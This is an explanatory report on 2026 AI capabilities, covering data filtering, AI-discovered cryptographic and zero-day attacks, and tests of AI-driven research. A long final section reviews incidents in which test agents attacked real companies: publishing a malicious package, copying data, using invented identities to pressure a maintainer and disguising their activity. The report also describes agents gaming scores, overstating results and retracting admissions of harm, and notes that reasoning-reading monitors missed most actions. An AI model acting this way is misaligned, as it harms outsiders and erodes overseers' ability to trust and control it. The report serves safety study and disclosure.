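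Removing the hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training seems to have delayed its hacking ability only briefly. K3 came out on 16 July and K3.1 Pro 14 weeks later. If Moonshot's models had gained those 57.2 points at a steady pace over that period, the 9.5 points lost to the removal would equal a little over two weeks of progress, or about four weeks on the estimate for single attempts. Progress is never that steady, and points near the top of a test are usually the hardest to gain, so the true delay could be longer, though it is still likely to be weeks rather than years. Z.ai achieved about the same delay more simply, by withholding the weights of GLM-5.3 for roughly two weeks after launch because of the cyber risk.

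Removing dangerous knowledge from one model helps defenders less when attackers can switch to another. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to release weights that would push the limits of AI hacking. The removal brought K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test to just below it. But an attacker could still download DeepSeek's model, so the best available score fell only from 90.5% to 85.7%. A developer that filters alone mostly reduces its own contribution to the danger. Every leading open-weight developer would have to filter to reduce the overall danger.

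If developers filtered dangerous biology knowledge out of training data, the effect on timelines could be larger. The ability to recall known techniques should spread quickly through open-weight models, but only as long as developers leave that knowledge in the data. With thorough filtering, open-weight models might match the reasoning of closed ones within months and still lack dangerous facts years later. Their users, or the models themselves, would then have to get those facts elsewhere.

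That would also change who could notice misuse. While only closed models have an ability, their providers can see much of how people use it, and AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Once they catch up, people can use the ability without a provider seeing it. Filtering would restore a little of this visibility, because a model that has to look things up sends requests to search engines, journals and scientific databases. Whoever runs those services could restrict the most dangerous material or watch for unusual patterns, but they would see nothing if the user had already downloaded the papers. Hacking would be even harder to detect this way, because the source code of much of the world's software is free to copy and reading it looks the same whatever the reader intends.

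## Methods nobody had published: the HAWK attack and a test of AI research

Developers can filter a technique out of a model's training data only if someone has already written it down. If models can invent dangerous methods, defenders also won't know what to look for.

Few of the threats described so far depend on new techniques. The FortiGate attacker relied on weak passwords, Palisade's agents broke into servers through common flaws, and a known pathogen is dangerous enough without improvement. But an attacker who wants to get into a system with no known weakness has to find a new one, and AI-driven AI research also seems to need new methods.

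### Sixty hours against a proposed standard

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A large enough quantum computer could break most signature systems in use today, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for new designs that would resist one. One candidate, HAWK, came from an international team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

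Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. To restore the intended security, the designers would have had to double the key size and give up much of HAWK's appeal. For the smallest version, the attack cut the estimated work of breaking a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

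Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. Several copies of the model worked together, with mathematical software and access to published research. The one researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The central idea therefore almost certainly came from the model.

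Earlier research had already shown what kind of weakness would allow a faster attack on HAWK, but not whether anyone could find one. The model could recall what to look for, but finding the weakness and working out how to use it required invention. In Boden's scheme this is exploratory creativity, because the model searched within the existing rules of the field.

The two years of review may also have been less thorough than they sound, since the reviewers had other candidates to examine. Late discoveries like this have also happened without AI, as when researchers completely broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic doesn't report how many other systems the model failed to weaken, so the HAWK case shows that a model can find such a weakness but not how often it would.

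Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Cryptographers study weakened versions of AES to judge how much safety margin the full cipher has, and the model made the best attack on one of these versions 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher is unaffected. At first the model did not attempt the problem and responded that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher, who contributed no cryptography, had to insist in a handful of short messages that it look for something worth publishing. Without those messages, the model would apparently have stopped.

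### An exploit for a flaw nobody had reported

Criminals may already have used AI to find a new weakness. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had a zero-day exploit, a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the maker about the flaw, and thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the maker has issued a fix, and that the criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered them.

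Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to turn it into an attack, though it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. Its evidence includes the style of the code, which had textbook-like explanations and a made-up severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the attack code. Google also argues that current models are good at spotting this type of flaw, which traditional scanning tools tend to miss. That makes discovery by AI plausible but doesn't rule out a human discoverer.

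Even if a model did find the flaw, doing so required much less invention than the HAWK attack, because the flaw was a new example of a familiar kind of mistake. An attacker facing a system with no known weakness usually needs only a new example of this sort, and models had been finding those in large numbers since spring. A well-designed cryptographic system may contain no familiar mistakes, so the HAWK result is stronger evidence of invention.

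### Epoch's test: rediscovering a training method

Both attacks leave some doubt about how much the model recalled. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that separates recall from invention more directly. Epoch picked a recently published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch then asked models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a training method that would do as well.

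GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to do the whole project themselves, including coming up with ideas, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Epoch measured how much each model's method improved on a strong existing one, as a share of the improvement SDPO achieved.

| Model | Access to the human method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
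| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5, second experiment | Text of the paper | Fell short of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably saw the paper in training | Tried to rebuild SDPO, gave up, and fell short |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably saw the paper in training | Highest score, from a partial rebuild, but still fell short |

Judged generously, Sol achieved 35% of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the changes the rules allowed. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. The 2% for Fable 5 comes from the full report by Owen (2026), and the summary treats it as no improvement. Sol's result was in line with other assessments. OpenAI had placed the model below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and METR (2026) did not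 believe it could fully automate AI research.

Recall and invention can be compared unusually directly here because the task and the measure stayed the same while the models' knowledge of the answer changed. Astra evidently knew the answer, SDPO, because it searched the starting code for that name, though its write-up never mentioned the method. Epoch knew exactly which idea would count as recall, whereas in most tests outsiders can only guess whether a model has seen something similar.

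Astra and Fable 5.1 are also stronger models, so some of their advantage in this comparison may come from better engineering. The experiment that gave Fable 5 the paper avoids this problem because it changes only the information available to the model.

Knowing the method wasn't enough to match its results, so a lack of invention can't fully explain the low scores. Suppose a model that knows the method achieves 60% of its gain (a made-up figure), and an equally able model that doesn't know it achieves 15%. Of the second model's 85 missing points, the missing idea would account for 45 and poor execution for 40. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several discouraging experiments even though SDPO works, which looks like a failure to adapt.

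Epoch also set a demanding standard, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and a human team with the same budget and no hint of the answer might often have found nothing that worked. The test used only one method, and another might have given a noticeably different result.

The models' own reports made the results harder to judge. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were. A company that used these models for research would have to check every result, and would lose much of the time saved.

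### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Epoch gave its models a number to raise, but much research starts with a question and no agreed measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of research by giving them the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

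Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors and full access to the web. Nobody had published the answers, so the agents couldn't look them up. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to step in for only one software fault. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

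The agents' ideas weren't bad either. Both reviewers noticed that the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and dropped the ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

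The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have questioned the approach itself. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget left.

Much of this is a failure of adaptation, as defined earlier. The agents could produce plausible new ideas, but when an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the idea or the experiment was at fault. Invention in research seems to depend on that skill, since few good ideas work the first time.

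The HAWK agents also nearly gave up too soon. One copy of Mythos Preview dismissed the central idea as infeasible, and the attack exists only because a second copy kept working on the idea until it succeeded. Those agents could settle the disagreement by building and running the attack, but the agents studying personas had no comparable way to find out that they had given up too soon.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the scores were far from borderline, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced nearly all the same failures. Both agents also made minor findings that interested the reviewers.

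### Does invention depend on quick, exact checks?

These results suggest that models have become inventive sooner in fields where they can check a result quickly and exactly. They can test an attack on a cipher by seeing whether it recovers the key, but experts can argue for months about whether a paper on personas adds anything to what is known.

There are two good reasons to expect this. First, quick checks make it practical to try many ideas. If one idea in 1,000 works and each takes a minute to check, an agent can test them all in about 17 hours. If each takes a day of training, the same search takes nearly three years unless it is spread across many computers. Second, exact checks help developers train the models, because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell which attempts succeeded.

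Mathematics in autumn 2026 fits the pattern well. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof dates from 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is, also with a proof in Lean (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

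The clearest comparison within AI research is between Fable 5's results in two tests. It gained almost nothing in Epoch's test, but *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that it used a new technique to beat the human record by 7.6% in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. A training run in that contest takes seconds, so the model could tell almost at once whether an idea helped. Epoch's test was also scored automatically, but experiments were slower and chance affected the results enough for the models to exploit it.

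Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers a similar contest, in which 18 models tried, across 153 runs, to speed up the training of a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the experiments in which agents beat a human baseline. Prime Intellect doubts whether methods from such a contest would carry over to training real models, so an invention that wins a quick contest may be of little use elsewhere.

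Some of the evidence fits less well:

- **The AES result was slow to verify.** Nobody can run that attack in full, because it needs an impossible amount of data. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The model could test parts of the idea by computer, so this is only a partial exception.
- **Quick checks aren't enough.** Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement in the image-classifier contest, although they had the same immediate feedback as Fable 5.
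- **Easy problems don't dominate in mathematics.** A counterexample is often the simplest kind of result to verify, yet djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. Proof-checking software may explain this, since it makes a long proof nearly as easy to verify as a counterexample.

The pattern may also be partly an illusion, because people recognise an invention only after somebody confirms that it works, which happens sooner in mathematics than in biology. A model could already have proposed an excellent laboratory method that nobody has tried. Anthropic did find that Mythos 5 rarely proposed anything in biology that reviewers considered new, but reviewers can't always tell from a plan which ideas would work.

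On balance the pattern looks real, though it is a tendency, not a limit. It implies that AI should invent new methods in hacking and cryptography well before it does so for biological weapons. A score also makes the results harder to rely on, because a model can cheat to raise it. Fable 5 gamed its score in the image-classifier contest, and both of Epoch's models inflated theirs. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no score, and found that the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims.

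Better automatic judges could extend quick checks to open-ended research. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train models to produce it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, and the human experts also rejected the final papers. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the agents' reviewer can tell good research from bad or would have rejected anything.

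### Faster research with human ideas

AI-driven research could become dangerous before models are any good at inventing methods, because people can supply the ideas. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

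The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

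A doubling is compatible with models that invent very little. If people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)**

Suppose people spend 40% of research time choosing ideas and judging results, and AI does the remaining 60% of the work ten times faster. Research then goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 2.5 times. If models also took over most of the choosing and judging, leaving people only 10% of the work, the ceiling would rise to ten times. Invention therefore affects how far research can accelerate more than whether it accelerates. This calculation is simplified, because faster experiments also help people find good ideas sooner.

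People disagree about whether the present acceleration is already a warning sign. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

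Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about Kirgis and colleagues' study, suggests that shortages of computing power or of data from real-world experiments could slow progress even if agents acquire better judgement. METR's finding is only weak evidence that no bottleneck exists, because some can't be seen until research reaches them.

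The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, warns that faster AI research could outpace the work of measuring what models can do, assessing the risks and testing protections. This is more likely because researchers can score within minutes how well a model writes code, but have no comparable test of whether it will behave well in a situation nobody foresaw. AI may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

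Progress on some safety problems can be scored. Anthropic had agents look for better ways to train a strong model using the judgements of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more able than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues note that, in a limited comparison, the agents improved on human researchers' results. The models were small and each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas. Testing whether those ideas also work on the largest models, where the safeguards matter most, would require slower and more expensive experiments.

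## The 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

In 2026, several AI agents taking tests of their hacking ability attacked real organisations that nobody had picked as targets. After OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases.

### What the testers disclosed

Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). All four happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic didn't tell them which systems they were allowed to attack.

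| Model | What happened to the task | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | The agent accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The agent used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Copied user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
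| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The agent chose a plan that involved a public software library | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

AISI's incident was different because it had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

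In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Google's case became public in September. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said that in May a Gemini model had guessed credentials and used public information to get into three websites it mistook for part of its test. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that she also said the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company. In August, Meta had confirmed that one of its models exploited a flaw in another company's service after an error by Irregular gave the model internet access, CTV News reported.

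Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and says the Google incident involved the same issue as the others. These cases are therefore closer to one containment failure affecting three companies than to three separate failures. They still show that models from different developers will attack real systems when given the same opportunity. Other testers may have had no such incidents. METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

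### Coping with a system and recognising that it is real

The agents coped fairly well with real systems that nobody had prepared for a test. After deciding to publish its package, Mythos 5 needed more than 1,000 further actions to do so, and it repeatedly changed its approach when something failed. The attacks were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords. As in the GTG-1002 campaign, the agents combined recalled techniques with some adaptation, though part of what looks like adaptation was persistence.

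The agents were much worse at working out where they were. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the systems were real. The gap was smaller for the research model, which treated 31% of the evidence as real while it was investigating the question, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

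So the models could recognise a real system but didn't use that ability to revise what they had been told. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in ARC-AGI-3 when it finished a level despite a false theory and then kept using the theory. A false belief about being in a simulation can last even longer, because commands work equally well on a real server and on a perfect copy, whereas an agent that misunderstands how a server works soon gets an error message. The agents got quick, exact feedback on whether an attack worked but almost none on whether it was hurting anyone.

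Training may have made this worse. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects its models may therefore assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in its incident. When Anthropic paused the record at various points and asked the model about its target, it said 89% of the time that the company was real. But 75% of the time it also said it had permission to be there, apparently because the company was reachable and had the right name.

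These incidents are evidence against the assumption that agents adapt poorly to new technical situations, which underlies the argument that they are harmless because they would get stuck outside a tidy test. The argument that a well-trained model would refuse to hurt real people depends instead on the model recognising that the people are real and acting on that, and Mythos 5 often did neither.

Making models better at distinguishing tests from reality wouldn't solve everything, because a model that can do this reliably could behave well only in tests. That would undermine developers' argument that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models do better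 because of improved training or because they notice they are being evaluated.

### Faulty set-up, obedience or recklessness?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He concluded from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures that containment mattered more than the attacker.

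The set-up clearly affected what the models did. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. When Anthropic replayed part of the research model's run and gave the model a permitted way to end the task, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

Some models took the opportunity much more readily than others, which a faulty set-up doesn't explain. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's open internet connection was also deliberate. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led agents to think no permitted solution existed, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

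The agents may instead have done as they were told. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026), a term that suggests a wish granted too literally. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* pointed out that the attacks wouldn't have happened without prompting.

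If obedience fully explained the behavior, an agent would stop once it learned that its target was real or off limits. Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the runs and letting the models continue from there.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
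| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live and public | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Continued in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
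| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Continued in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never continued |

Obedience explains Opus 4.7's behaviour fairly well. The model mostly stopped when it learned that it lacked permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that. Its fault was carelessness, since it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

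It explains Mythos 5 much less well. Evidence changed what the model wrote about the internet but not what it did, and a direct reminder had much less effect within three turns. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

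Mythos 5's training history supports this judgement. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done, and another without them. It released the version without them, which its employees found much more usable, but now thinks omitting the exercises was a mistake. A copy trained with a wider range of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, while the released model averaged 4.1. Both models took the same test, so the set-up can't account for the difference.

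These explanations can all be partly right. The faulty set-up gave the models access to real targets, a misleading instruction explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, and recklessness best explains what Mythos 5 did. To separate these causes, testers would run each model from the start with accurate instructions, a list of permitted systems and a working way to give up, and then remove these one at a time. But they would have to do this in a simulation, where a model that concludes its surroundings are fake is right. In Anthropic's simulated runs, models did severe harm only after deciding that at least part of the situation was fake.

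### Whether the agents hid what they were doing

Anthropic found no attempt in its four incidents to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the task. But not everything Mythos 5 wrote was necessarily candid. When Anthropic interrupted the replayed run to ask about possible harm, the model acknowledged it 13% of the time, or 27% if Anthropic promised that no operator would read the answer. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

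Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs of doubts that it hadn't written down. The tools for reading that activity can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. They don't establish that the model knew its statements were false.

The AISI incident was worse in this respect because the agent invented identities and, when somebody challenged it in public, tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. AISI describes deception aimed at outsiders, and it could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Even so, Anthropic's findings of no concealment and no coordination cover only its own four incidents, and the same model both concealed its activity and coordinated in AISI's test.

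### What the incidents add to the case for unplanned harm

Agents have now harmed outsiders without anyone intending it and, as far as the evidence shows, without any aim of their own. This happened when agents had a task they couldn't complete, an open connection and no clear limits. The same conditions could easily arise at a business that leaves an agent working overnight.

However, these agents had instructions to hack something, and the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but in its own simulations Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs on software and data tasks unrelated to hacking. Mythos 5.1 never did, so developers may be able to train much of this behaviour out.

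The damage was limited. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to security companies that scan new software. But all four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same real company for their target. If thousands of copies of one model meet the same confusing situation, they may all make the same mistake, and the harm could be far greater than one would expect from any single run.

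Nobody can yet estimate how often this would happen. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but many of the others may have had no way to reach the internet. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 comes from a few days of unusual tests.

The cases in which agents stopped offer little reassurance. In July, Anthropic thought the research model's decision to stop might be a sign that newer models respond better. But when it replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance were the same and independent for each further ten actions, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but its statement doesn't include any such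 replays.

The incidents are also not evidence that agents can survive on their own. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours on computers that the testers provided, and none of the models copied itself elsewhere. One agent tried eight times to abandon its task, which makes it a poor example of a system trying to keep itself running.

### How the actions came to light

| Case | When it happened | How the testers or developer learned of it | Approximate delay |
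|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found records that its first search had missed | Seven months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the other three | April | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Three months |
| Google | May | Irregular notified the companies in late July | Two months |
| AISI | 25–28 July | General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers | Up to three days |

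AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, so most of the delay was in noticing the problem. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and is now adding some. Victims weren't a reliable source of warnings either. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, although the software library removed the malicious package in under an hour.

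Searching old records is also slow and can miss incidents. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records after finding the fourth incident. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found no further cases as serious.

Better monitors would have caught some of these incidents sooner. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But it caught the research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone.
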